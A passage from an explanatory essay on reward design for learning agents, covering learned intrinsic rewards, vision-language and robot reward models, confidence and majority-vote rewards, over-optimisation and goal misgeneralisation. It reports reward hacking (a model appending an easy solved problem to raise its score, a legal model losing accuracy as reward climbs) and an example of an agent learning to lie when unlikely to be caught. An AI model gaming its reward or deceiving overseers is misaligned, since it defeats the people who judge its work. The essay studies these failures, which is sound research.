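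Evolution needs many lives to find out which changes help. Zheng, Oh and Singh developed a more direct method in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018). They calculate how a small change to the reward function would alter what the agent learns, and how that would affect its score on the task. The method has two nested loops. In the inner loop, the agent adjusts its policy θ to earn more of the reward defined by η, the numbers that specify the reward function:

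θ′ = θ + α × (gradient of the agent's reward with respect to θ)

In the outer loop, the training program adjusts η to raise the outer objective J after the agent has learned:

η ← η + β × (effect of η on θ′) × (effect of θ′ on J)

Here α and β set the size of the steps.

Suppose an agent chooses between A and B, and J assigns 1 to A and 0 to B. The agent picks A with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ), which starts at 0.5 because θ starts at 0. Its internal reward for A is η, which also starts at 0, and its internal reward for B is always 0.

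1. For an agent with θ = 0, the gradient is 0.25η. With α = 4, one step of learning gives θ′ = η. Since η is 0, the agent learns nothing.
2. Raising η by a small amount would raise θ′ by the same amount, so the first effect is 1. Near θ′ = 0, raising θ′ raises J a quarter as fast, so the second effect is 0.25.
3. With β = 4, the outer loop therefore raises η from 0 to 4 × 1 × 0.25 = 1.
4. A new agent that learns from this reward reaches θ′ = 1 after one step, and then picks A 73% of the time.

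*What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng et al., 2019) extends the outer loop over an agent's whole lifetime. The training program repeatedly draws a new task and a new agent with a random policy, and the agent learns only from the intrinsic reward. A separate value function estimates how much more of the outer objective the agent will accumulate in its lifetime, so the program can update the reward function before that lifetime ends. Because each agent starts from scratch, the reward function has to be useful to beginners as well as competent agents.

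### More recent searches

The outer loop can also learn subgoals for an agent to pursue on the way to a larger goal, as in work by Veeriah and colleagues (2021) that *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025) describes. Zheng and colleagues' update works only for agents that adjust their policies by gradients, but *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) derives a version for any reinforcement learning agent.

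*Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (2025) trains a model to propose reward functions. An inner agent trains on each proposed function, and its performance on validation problems becomes the proposing model's reward. On household tasks described in text and two sets of maths problems, average performance rose on both the validation problems and separate test problems, so the proposing model didn't merely exploit the validation problems. But the test problems came from the same benchmarks, so the result doesn't show that the rewards would work for other kinds of tasks.

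These methods also lack some of the guarantees of older ones. Certain kinds of reward shaping provably leave the best policy unchanged, but *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that no such theorem exists for one two-loop method, which learns how much weight to give each bonus. This can be an advantage for a limited learner such as the bird, which needed a reward that changed its best policy. It also means a designer has to check what a learned reward encourages.

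The outer objective also needs careful design. *InterReal* (2026) uses an outer loop to adjust the reward for simulated humanoids that learn to handle objects by imitating people. The paper calls the design of the outer loop's own reward "crucial" and bases that reward on a few measures of how far the movement strays from the intended positions. If those measures miss something important, such as how hard the robot grips, the outer loop gets no signal to include it in the inner reward.

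The result of a search also depends on the training environments and on the candidate rewards the designer allows. The bird's best reward depended on how recently it had taken each action. The search could find that reward only because Singh and colleagues had guessed that recency might matter and included it among the options.

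## Can a reward be read out of a trained model's representations?

Singh and colleagues' search needs a designer to list the features that might matter, but a network trained on a large collection of video, images or text learns its own. If some of those features track progress on a task, a designer could compute a reward from them instead of writing a new reward function for each task.

### Distance to a goal image

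Suppose a designer gives a robot a picture of a finished task, such as a closed drawer. A trained network φ turns this picture, g, and each camera image, x, into lists of numbers. The reward is the reduction in distance between the two lists:

r = ‖φ(x_t) − φ(g)‖ − ‖φ(x_{t+1}) − φ(g)‖

The table uses lists of just two numbers, with the goal at (4, 3).

| Event | Representation of the camera image | Distance to goal | Reward |
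|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | 5 | – |
| The arm reaches the drawer | (4, 0) | 3 | 2 |
| The arm slips | (4, −1) | 4 | −1 |
| The arm pushes the drawer | (4, 2) | 1 | 3 |
| The drawer closes | (4, 3) | 0 | 1 |

The rewards add up to 5, the starting distance, just as the rewards for drinking added up to the total fall in drive. The robot therefore can't collect extra reward by moving back and forth.

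This only helps if the distance shrinks as the robot makes progress. Suppose the goal is a cup inside a closed drawer, and the robot starts with the drawer closed and the cup on the table. The robot has to open the drawer, but doing so makes the picture look less like the goal. A better measure would be how much work remains.

Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022), in *VIP*, tried to learn such a measure from Ego4D, a large collection of first-person videos of people doing everyday tasks. The name stands for Value-Implicit Pre-training. The training program picks clips at random and treats the last frame of each clip as its goal. Every earlier frame has a reward of −1, so a frame's value depends on how many steps remain. The program then adjusts φ so that distance in the representation plays the part of this value with its sign reversed. Ideally, each frame's distance d from the goal would satisfy

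d(now) = 1 + γd(next)

With γ = 0.9, frames one, two and three steps before the end would be at distances of 1, 1.9 and 2.71. The program needs only the order of the frames, not a record of the people's movements. If people in the videos usually open a drawer before putting something in it, an open drawer can end up closer to the goal than a closed one.

Ma and colleagues then froze the network and used it with robots that did not appear in the videos. In a simulated kitchen with 12 tasks, a planner tried out many sequences of movements and chose those with the most reward. It succeeded in about 30% of cases, and in 44% when it could try more sequences. With rewards from two other pretrained networks, a stronger planner often did worse, because it got better at finding movements that earned reward without advancing the task.

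They also tested four tasks on a real robot arm, with about 20 demonstrations of each. One version of the robot copied all the demonstrated movements equally, and another gave more weight to movements that VIP scored as progress.

| Task | Copying equally | Weighting by VIP reward |
|---|---|---|
| Closing a drawer | 50% | 100% |
| Pushing a bottle | 50% | 90% |
| Placing a melon | 10% | 60% |
| Folding a towel | 20% | 90% |

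Each figure comes from only ten attempts, but the improvement is large on every task. The robot did not learn by trial and error here, so the reward only had to pick out the useful parts of good demonstrations. When the researchers trained φ on the 20 demonstrations alone, the robot failed every time, so the general videos of people were evidently essential.

### Similarity to a sentence

A goal is easier to describe in a sentence than to show in an image, which requires someone to complete the task first, or at least to arrange the scene. CLIP, a family of *vision-language models*, learned from pairs of images and captions to represent each image and its caption as similar lists of numbers. The reward can then be the cosine similarity between CLIP's representations of the camera image and a description of the goal, which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they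 are at right angles.

Suppose "a humanoid robot kneeling" has the representation (1, 0). An image of the robot standing might be (0.6, 0.8), which gives a reward of 0.6. Half kneeling might be (0.8, 0.6), with a reward of 0.8, and fully kneeling might be (0.96, 0.28), with a reward of 0.96. The reward is the similarity rather than the change in similarity, so the robot keeps receiving reward as long as it stays on its knees.

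Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used this reward to train a simulated humanoid to hold eight poses. One of the researchers judged the results, counting an attempt as a success if the humanoid held the pose for at least half the time. It succeeded in every attempt at five of the poses, including kneeling, the splits and the lotus position. It managed "hands on hips" in 64% of attempts, and never managed "arms crossed" or "standing on one leg". The researchers suspect that CLIP couldn't distinguish the two arm poses from ordinary standing, and that the humanoid's round feet may have made it impossible to balance on one leg.

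In the standard simulator, the robot learned to kneel in only 36% of attempts. More realistic colours and textures raised this to 91%, and also using a better camera angle raised it to 100%. Appearance mattered because CLIP had learned from ordinary pictures and handled the simulator's abstract graphics poorly.

Model size also mattered, since only the largest of four CLIP models gave rewards that could train an agent to kneel. Agreement with human labels, however, rose smoothly with size, so a reward model can improve steadily before it becomes good enough for an agent to learn from. Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, also found that larger models gave more accurate rewards and produced more capable agents.

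A larger model can't supply information that the sentence leaves out. "A humanoid robot kneeling" doesn't specify whether the robot may damage the floor as it goes down. Rocamonde and colleagues expect this problem to grow with more complex tasks, and recommend monitoring the trained agent independently of the reward model.

### Reward models for real robots

More recent systems score a video of a robot's whole attempt. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained two such models to score attempts from 1 (no progress) to 5 (complete success). Robot datasets consist mostly of successes, so the researchers created examples of failure in two ways. They paired successful videos with different instructions, so that a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt to clean the pot. They also cut videos short before the task was finished.

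Removing the manufactured failures from the training data raised the smaller model's average error on the test videos from 0.85 to 1.45 points.

The test set contains 2,831 attempts by 14 types of robot, with scores that people checked. Of 22 models, the larger RoboReward model had the lowest average error, 0.67 points. GPT-5 mini followed with 0.69, while Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google had trained specifically for robotics, had 0.91. Errors varied widely between settings, so a designer who relies on the average could choose a model that works badly on her own robot. GPT-5's error was 0.28 on one set of videos and 1.37 on another, and the best RoboReward model was off by 1.39 points on a two-armed robot.

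Lee and colleagues then used the scores to train a real robot arm by trial and error on two tasks. The table gives its success rate over 20 attempts.

| Source of reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward (larger model) | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

An error of less than one point can therefore be small enough for useful learning, but the person's judgement was still better, at least for the toy monkey. On the drawer, the person and RoboReward differed by only two attempts out of 20.

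Earlier benchmarks couldn't reveal all of these weaknesses. According to Lee and colleagues, the OpenGVL leaderboard (2025) asked 14 models to estimate progress during expert videos of six tasks. Every video showed a success, so the test couldn't show whether a model would recognise a failure. Instruction wording is another weak point. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) concerns vision-language reward models that give the same robot movement contradictory rewards when someone paraphrases the instruction. A robot trained with such a model could learn different behaviour from two instructions that mean the same thing.

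### Confidence as a reward

Language models allow a stricter test of the same idea, although text is not sensory input. The test is stricter because researchers can check a maths answer exactly, and so can compare a reward the model computes for itself with one based on the correct answer. The rewards below are computed from the model's output probabilities or its finished answers, not from distances between hidden representations.

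A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, used a measure of confidence called *self-certainty* as the only reward:

self-certainty = −(1 / n|V|) Σᵢ Σⱼ ln(|V| × pᵢⱼ)

Here n is the number of tokens in the answer, |V| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and pᵢⱼ is the probability of token j at position i. The formula measures how far the probabilities are from being equal. With a vocabulary of two tokens, probabilities of 50% and 50% give a score of 0, 90% and 10% give 0.51, and 99% and 1% give 1.61. The score is the same whether the favoured token is right or wrong.

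The model writes seven answers to each problem. The training algorithm, GRPO, makes answers with above-average self-certainty more likely and the others less likely. Zhao and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model this way on 7,500 maths problems. They compared it with copies that were also trained with GRPO, but rewarded for correct answers or for matching the most common answer. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

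| Reward during training | School maths (GSM8K) | Harder maths (MATH500) | Writing code (LiveCodeBench) | Reasoning about code (CRUXEval-O) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Correct answer | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Most common answer | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

Rewarding self-certainty produced most of the improvement in maths that rewarding correct answers did, and more improvement in code, which was not part of the training. Zhao and colleagues think self-certainty helps because it rewards the whole reasoning process and not just the result.

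Some of the gains must have come largely from learning to give usable answers. Before training, a smaller model often produced repetitive nonsense when given questions in a chat format. Training raised its GSM8K score from 0.2% to 71.1%, more than it could have gained by learning arithmetic from its own confidence.

The researchers also tried scoring the answers with a frozen copy of the original model. After about 100 updates, the model in training began adding an easy, already solved problem to the end of its answers, which raised its score while its accuracy collapsed. This didn't happen when the scorer was updated along with the model.

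### Agreement as a reward

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) based the reward on agreement between answers instead of confidence in each one. Its method, test-time reinforcement learning, trains a model on test questions without showing it the correct answers. The model answers each question 64 times, and the most common answer becomes the label. Answers that match the label get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. For example, if five attempts give 12, 12, 12, 15 and 20, the rewards are 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0.

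On AIME 2024, a difficult maths competition, this raised a seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 12.9% to 40.2%. On the easier MATH-500, accuracy rose from 46.7% to 83.4%, close to the result of training the same model on the correct answers to those questions. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell slightly, from 29.1% to 27.7%.

The models' answers also became much shorter. On the easiest MATH-500 questions, a smaller model's average answer shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624. Answers were limited to 3,072 tokens, so some of the gain may have come from finishing within that limit.

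Even so, the method's success on AIME is surprising, because the most common answer was correct for only 37% of questions at first. Zuo and colleagues point out that 92% of the individual rewards were still correct. For example, if the right answer is 15, and ten attempts give 12 three times, 15 once and six other wrong answers once each, the label is 12. The six other wrong answers still correctly get a reward of 0, which Zuo and colleagues call a "lucky hit".

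This figure is less reassuring than it looks. Six of the ten rewards in the example are correct, but training makes only the three wrong 12s more likely, and it makes the correct 15 less likely. So when a question's label is wrong, the reward trains the model toward a wrong answer. The overall improvement must come from questions where the most common answer is right, and from what the model learns on them and applies elsewhere.

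### How agreement sharpens both knowledge and mistakes

Suppose a model gives three different answers to a question, and each round of training doubles the odds of the most common one.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| After one round | 67% | 20% | 13% |
| After two rounds | 80% | 12% | 8% |

If A is correct, accuracy on this question rises from 50% to 80%. If B is correct, it falls from 30% to 12%. With seven questions of the first kind and three of the second, average accuracy rises from 44% to about 60% because the model more often gives the answers it already favoured, without having learned any new facts.

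If training on one question had no effect on the others, accuracy in this example could never rise above 70%, the share of questions on which the right answer is the most common. Zuo and colleagues' models exceeded this kind of limit. On one set of competition problems, a model's average accuracy after training was more than 20 percentage points above that of its original majority answers. Training on some questions must therefore have changed which answer was most common on others.

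A model needs some relevant knowledge for this to work. When Zuo and colleagues trained a small model separately on each difficulty level of MATH-500, its accuracy rose by 45 points on the easiest questions and by 17 points on the hardest.

Mistakes can also persist. If all the sampled answers to a question agree, they all get the same reward. GRPO compares each reward with the group's average, so the difference is zero and the model learns nothing more from that question. If the shared answer is wrong, only training on other questions can correct it.

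Rewarding a model for self-certainty can have a similar effect without a vote. Confident answers tend to be correct more often than uncertain ones, so the reward can favour good reasoning. But when the model is confidently wrong, the reward strengthens the error.

### When the gains reverse

In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a model keeps training on its own confidence. They used self-certainty and two rewards based on *entropy*, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible tokens. They showed mathematically that, under simplifying assumptions, training on any of the three rewards reduces the model's entropy, so its answers become less varied.

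Most of the base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, improved for about 20 updates and then got worse, sometimes falling below their starting accuracy. The next table shows how one model's answers on MATH500 changed. An answer is in the wrong format if, for example, the model doesn't put its final result in the required box.

| Updates | Right answer, right format | Right answer, wrong format | All right answers | Wrong answers |
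|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 | 205 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 | 206 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 | 235 |

(The paper gives 235 as the number of right answers after 40 updates, but its own breakdown adds up to 261 right and 235 wrong.)

At first, the model gives 28 more answers that are both right and in the right format, but it finds about as many right answers, in any format, as it did before training. After another 20 updates, it finds fewer right answers.

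Zhang and colleagues link the decline to the loss of words such as "but" and "wait", which often mark the point where a model reconsiders. In this model, such words became less than half as frequent within 40 updates. They suggest that the model at first hesitates too much, sometimes running out of space, and later commits too early to its first idea. This explanation fits the results, but they did not test whether restoring the words would restore accuracy.

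The results are hard to reconcile with the stable training that Zhao and colleagues reported, since both teams used self-certainty, the same maths problems and, in some runs, the same base model. Differences in training software and settings may explain the discrepancy. Zhao and colleagues found that their results depended on how strongly they penalised the model for moving away from its starting point. A scorer that changes with the model may prevent the trick with the extra problem but not overconfidence.

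The variety of a model's outputs at the start of training also matters. Instruction-trained models started with lower entropy and gained little. Zhang and colleagues blended the weights of a base model and its instruction-trained version in different proportions. Blends with up to 15% of the instruction-trained model improved considerably, but a blend with 20% hardly improved. A base model with extensive maths training was an exception to the general decline and continued to improve. This suggests that confidence is a better guide when the model already knows the subject well.

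*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that majority rewards are reliable only while the correct answer holds the majority. Its method tracks the share of attempts that give the leading answer and how often the leading answer changes. These measures can help detect problems without access to the correct answer, but they can't establish which answer is right, because a model can agree steadily on a wrong one.

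Researchers have tried several remedies:

- *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises majority voting for discarding everything except the winning answer, and proposes to use the whole distribution of answers.
- *TTRV* (2025), which applies the method to vision-language models, rewards each answer according to how common it is and adds a term based on entropy. It reports better results than simple majority voting, but common mistakes still earn more than rare correct answers.
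- *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an external tool to check answers, so that a popular wrong answer need not win.

The last approach addresses the problem most directly, because a tool can provide evidence that the model's own answers do not contain. Using a tool also means that the reward is no longer purely internal.

### What still comes from outside

None of these methods removes the designer or other people from the process.

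| Reward | What the system computes | What people still supply |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to a goal image | Progress between camera images | The goal image and the videos of human activity |
| Similarity to a sentence | Match between image and text | The sentence, and the captioned images used in training |
| Robot reward model | A score for a whole attempt | The instruction, the scoring scale and many of the training examples |
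| Self-certainty | Confidence in each answer | The problems and the original training text |
| Majority agreement | The most common answer | The problems, the original training text and the rule for comparing answers |

A young finch also gets his standard from outside, but he then practises without anyone setting him exercises, whereas a language model rewarded for matching the majority of its own answers depends heavily on which questions it gets. *SelectTTRL* (2026) keeps this majority reward and only selects the training questions. *Learning on the Job* (2025) trains a model on tasks from an existing collection that are relevant to the test. This beat majority rewards on most benchmarks for two of its three models. For one model, following it with majority training gave the best maths results.

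The decision to stop training also depends on information from outside the model. Zhang and colleagues used the correct answers to the test problems to see that their models' accuracy peaked after about 20 updates. The models' confidence would not have revealed the peak, because it kept rising while accuracy fell.

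## Why can an accurate learned reward function still misdirect behaviour?

The best robot reward models were off by less than one point on average, and a robot could learn from their scores. But researchers measure average error on a fixed set of examples, whereas an agent in training searches for high rewards, including those that are high by mistake.

Suppose a learned reward function covers 1,000 equally common situations. It is correct in 999 of them, where rewards range evenly from 0 to 9. In the last, it gives 10 when the true reward is 0. Its mean error is only 10/1,000 = 0.01, but an agent that can reach any situation will choose the faulty one, where the error is 10, because the learned reward is highest there.

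A learned reward function misdirects behaviour less when the optimiser is weaker. In *best-of-N* selection, for example, an agent draws N situations at random and keeps the one with the highest learned reward.

| N | Chance of choosing the faulty situation | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 1% | 8.2 | 8.1 |
| 30 | 3% | 8.7 | 8.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 9.0 | 8.1 |
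| 1,000 | 63% | 9.6 | 3.3 |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 10.0 | 0.0 |

True reward peaks at about N = 30 and then falls, while learned reward keeps rising. Researchers call this *over-optimisation*. Someone who saw only the learned reward would think the agent was still improving.

### Regret and coverage

*Regret* is the true reward that an agent misses by not following a better policy:

regret = average true reward of the better policy − average true reward of the agent's policy

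In the example, always choosing the best ordinary situation brings 9 and always choosing the faulty one brings 0, so the regret is 9.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse regret for a language model that writes N answers and keeps the one a reward model scores highest. They write ε² for the reward model's mean squared error on the original model's answers. A policy's *coverage coefficient* C depends on how much more often it gives each answer than the original model does. It is the average of that ratio over the policy's own answers. The two quantities limit the average error that a policy can run into:

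average error under the policy ≤ √(C × ε²)

In the example, ε² = 10²/1,000 = 0.1. A policy that keeps the original probabilities has C = 1, so its average error is at most √0.1 ≈ 0.32. A policy that always picks the faulty situation picks it 1,000 times as often as under the original probabilities, so C = 1,000 and the limit rises to √(1,000 × 0.1) = 10. Low training error therefore guarantees a low average error only for policies that stay close to the training data.

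For best-of-N, Huang and colleagues prove that regret is at most about

C × log(1/ε) / N + √(N × ε²)

leaving out constants and the range of the rewards. C now refers to the better policy, and N has to be large enough compared with C. The left-hand term shrinks as N grows, because a larger sample is more likely to include a good answer. The right-hand term grows, because a larger sample is also more likely to include an answer that the reward model overrates. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which regret really does grow this way, so the problem isn't just a loose bound.

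Changing how the agent uses the scores can restore a guarantee. A common method multiplies each answer's original probability by a number proportional to exp(reward/β), where a smaller β means stronger optimisation. A linear rule instead multiplies it by max(0, (reward − λ)/β), with λ set so that the probabilities add up to 1. With β = 0.1, the agent in the example picks the faulty situation more than 99.9% of the time under the exponential rule and about 2% of the time under the linear rule. For a fixed β, the linear rule's guarantee holds however many answers the agent samples. But the best β depends on C and ε, which a designer usually doesn't know, and no method can guarantee a good result if the original model almost never gives good answers.

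*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) objects to squared error because doubling every learned reward changes the error but not which answer wins. The paper proves that best-of-N is optimal if researchers measure how often the reward model picks the right winner from a pair. The objection is fair, but it doesn't make a large N safe. Even the faulty reward function above orders 99.8% of random pairs correctly, and the paper itself adds a correction to limit the exploitation of errors.

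### How much over-optimisation do researchers find?

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), a large "gold" reward model replaced human judges. Smaller reward models learned from its labels on pairs of answers, and a language model was then optimised to raise the smaller models' scores. As optimisation continued, the gold model's scores for the language model's answers rose at first and then fell.

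Gao and colleagues measured optimisation by *KL divergence*, which expresses how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original. If d is the square root of this divergence, the change in gold reward was close to

best-of-N: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to the data. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the gain from best-of-N peaks at d = 2 and falls to zero by d = 4. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data reduced over-optimisation.

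Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, updated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the largest gain a reward model can support grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the designer allows. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, so it doubles the divergence worth allowing and raises the possible gain by about 41%. Letting K grow faster than log M risks over-optimisation. The formula fitted well, but for the smallest reward models a fit to log M without the square root was almost as good. The team has yet to test the law with human judges or a full reinforcement learning run.

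*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports that a legal reasoning model's accuracy fell by 43 percentage points during training while its reward climbed. Of 320 test questions, the model got 141 wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and got only 4 right that it had previously missed. Its answers became longer and contained more citations and legal jargon. But *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) found that gold reward did not rise and then fall under best-of-N sampling with up to 256 answers, and found no clear over-optimisation in a pilot of reinforcement learning. These results are compatible because the point at which gold reward peaks depends on the reward model's errors and on how hard the agent searches.

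The problem also occurs in methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports much the same curve for these methods, and correcting for answer length did not remove it.

### When the data fit several reward functions

A reward function can also fit every available example and still be wrong elsewhere. Suppose a delivery robot trains in a garden where a fence surrounds the flower bed.

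| Event | Reward function 1 | Reward function 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Delivering the parcel | 1 | 1 |
| Each step | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Crossing the flower bed | −10 | 0 |

No route in training crosses the bed, so both functions rank the possible routes the same way and produce the same behaviour. Then the owner takes down the fence, and crossing the bed would save five steps. A robot with function 2 gains 0.5 by trampling the flowers, while a robot with function 1 walks round the bed.

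In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show that even infinite data can leave this kind of ambiguity. Data from one environment can leave the rewards for events that can't happen there completely undetermined. Ambiguity is harmless if all the reward functions that fit the data lead to the same result in the intended use. Doubling every reward, for example, doesn't change the best policy. The two garden functions lead to the same result only while the fence is up.

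More examples from the fenced garden wouldn't help. The robot needs a different kind of evidence, such as demonstrations in a garden without a fence or a person's opinion of an imagined route through the flowers.

### The right reward and the wrong goal

Even a correct reward function doesn't determine what an agent will pursue in new situations. In a 2022 experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent learned to play CoinRun, a platform game, by earning reward for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, still skilfully avoiding obstacles.

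This is called *goal misgeneralisation*. The reward function was correct in training and would have been correct in the new levels too. But in training, "get the coin" and "go to the far right" earned the same reward, so the agent could have learned either goal. In the garden, by contrast, the reward function itself was ambiguous.

Byrnes attributes the failure to how agents plan. An agent normally judges a new plan by its learned value function, and the reward function can correct that judgement only after the agent has acted. His example is a person who refuses an addictive drug because she has learned to expect that addiction would be bad, even though taking the drug would produce a strong innate reward. Most people would approve of her choice, but a designer who relied on the reward function to predict an AI system's behaviour in a similar case would be wrong.

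CoinRun shows that goal misgeneralisation can happen, but not how common it is in today's language models. Testing for it requires separating the intended goal from whatever accompanied it in training. That was easy with one coin, but a language model's reward may correlate with a confident tone, a particular format and the grader's approval. The legal reasoning model isn't a clear case of goal misgeneralisation, because its training reward itself diverged from accuracy.

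### The case for designing reward functions

In 2025 Byrnes argued that researchers have neglected the more basic question of which reward functions would produce an agent that cares about people. Reinforcement learning textbooks cover in detail how an agent maximises reward but include little about what the reward should be. He finds the same imbalance in neuroscience, where researchers study how the brain learns from reward much more than they study the innate circuits that generate it.

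Byrnes thinks judging an agent only by its visible behaviour is dangerous. Suppose an agent gains 2 points by lying but loses 10 if someone notices. On average, lying earns it 2 − 9 = −7 points when the chance of discovery is 90%, and 2 − 1 = +1 when the chance is 10%. An agent that can tell these cases apart learns to lie only when it is unlikely to be caught.

Byrnes takes humans as evidence that something better is possible. People often care about a friend who is far away and will never find out what they did. He proposes that innate responses to other people train a predictor, much as food in the mouth trains a predictor for salivation. This predictor also responds to the thought of a friend's suffering, and that response affects reward. Because the predictor learns only when people are present, it doesn't gradually learn that absent friends don't matter. Byrnes describes this mechanism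 as a hypothesis that needs much more experimental support.

Readers raised several objections:

- One asked whether researchers could search for good reward functions in simulated societies. Byrnes replied that a search is useless if every candidate is dangerous, so theorists first need to find a set that includes some safe ones. He agreed that trial and error might then be needed to set the strength of each drive, but warned that a simulation can differ from the real world in ways that matter.
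- Another suggested inferring people's wishes from their behaviour, as some alignment researchers already propose. Byrnes counts this as part of the same field but doubts that it would be enough. An agent that learns its own concepts from scratch has no label telling it which of them stands for a human being. He also doubts that wanting what a particular person wants at the moment would solve the larger problem.
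- A third recommended formal goals that would let people shut an agent down, combined with training that makes the agent maximise its reward. Byrnes answered that such proposals describe what an agent should want, whereas a reward function is code that has to produce that motivation. If programmers could already express the right motivation exactly in code, he asked, why not put it straight into the agent's planner?

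Human social instincts show that reward-based learning can produce real concern for others, but they also allow cruelty to outsiders, and some people have very little concern for anyone. Humans also live among others of roughly equal power and can't copy themselves or easily rewrite their own drives. Instincts that work under those conditions might fail in a much more capable agent.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, offer a mathematical argument for part of Byrnes's concern. They study agents whose reward depends only on outcomes, not on how the agent brings them about. For a highly capable agent to stay above a safety threshold, they prove, the learned reward function must contain at least

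(1/p) × D

bits of information about what the designer wants. Here p is the greatest chance that such an agent could bring about any one particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D is larger when optimising an arbitrary reward function would turn out worse compared with the threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and an arbitrary reward function would bring about 0.01, D is 2.3 bits. With p at one in a million, the designer must supply at least 2.3 million bits. A comparison between two answers gives at most one bit, so this would take more than two million comparisons.

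That is a lot of data, though not an impossible amount. Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be vastly greater, because any exact future is extremely hard to bring about. But their theorem assumes that learning about one outcome, or one group of similar outcomes, gives no information about the others. Real reward models do generalise, so the theorem shows how disaster could happen but not how likely it is.

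### How well do the remedies work?

A designer can make an agent cautious where the reward model is uncertain, for example by training several reward models and using the lowest score each answer receives. If three models rate a faulty answer 10, 2 and 3, and a good one 9, 9 and 8, the agent compares 2 with 8 and picks the good one. This fails if all three models make the same mistake. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a theoretical justification for combining reward models, and *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, cautious selection can beat best-of-N. Huang and colleagues also tested their cautious method on school maths problems. As N grew, accuracy eventually fell under best-of-N but held up under their method.

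Limiting optimisation helps when the learned reward's errors are in answers that the original policy rarely gives. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows this in a small model where every quantity can be calculated. When the learned reward overrated answers that were rare at first, moderate optimisation raised true reward from 0.31 to about 0.67, and stronger optimisation lowered it to 0.40. When the error was in an answer that was already common, true reward fell from the start, so staying close to the original policy doesn't protect against mistakes that it already makes often.

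Designers usually limit optimisation with a penalty on KL divergence. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked much like stopping training early and did not increase the gold reward achieved at a given divergence. Marklund and colleagues prove that under mild conditions some learned reward function, even one with very little information, can improve on an uninformed policy if the agent's optimisation is weak enough. Their theorem doesn't provide a way to find that reward function or the right limit. Byrnes points out that stopping an agent's motivations from changing can keep it from exploiting errors in the reward, but may also leave it with a goal it learned by accident.

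Fresh feedback can correct errors after an agent has found them. Gao and colleagues estimate that dividing training into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds βd log k to the final gold reward. Going from one round to two would therefore help as much as going from two to four. They derived this estimate from their formula under simplifying assumptions and did not test it. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also concludes that repeated retraining slows over-optimisation but brings diminishing gains.

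The type of feedback used to train the reward model also matters. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), updating a reward model brought it back into line with an expert model's judgements. But when the reward model learned only from the expert's scores, the agent over-optimised it again within 200 training steps of every update. A reward model that also learned from the expert's written comments was considerably more robust.

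Designers can also check a reward function before using it. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) proposes the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which measures how closely a reward function's ranking of possible behaviours agrees with a person's, without needing access to the true reward. In a study of 11 practitioners, using the coefficient made participants 41% more successful at choosing reward functions that trained good policies, and 82% preferred having it.

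Eleven people are a small sample, and the coefficient covers only behaviour that someone has ranked. In the opening example, a check of 100 random situations would miss the faulty one about 90% of the time. Researchers would be much more likely to find the error by training an agent on the reward function in a safe test environment and asking people to judge the situations it seeks out.

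## Will an agent that computes its own reward manipulate it?

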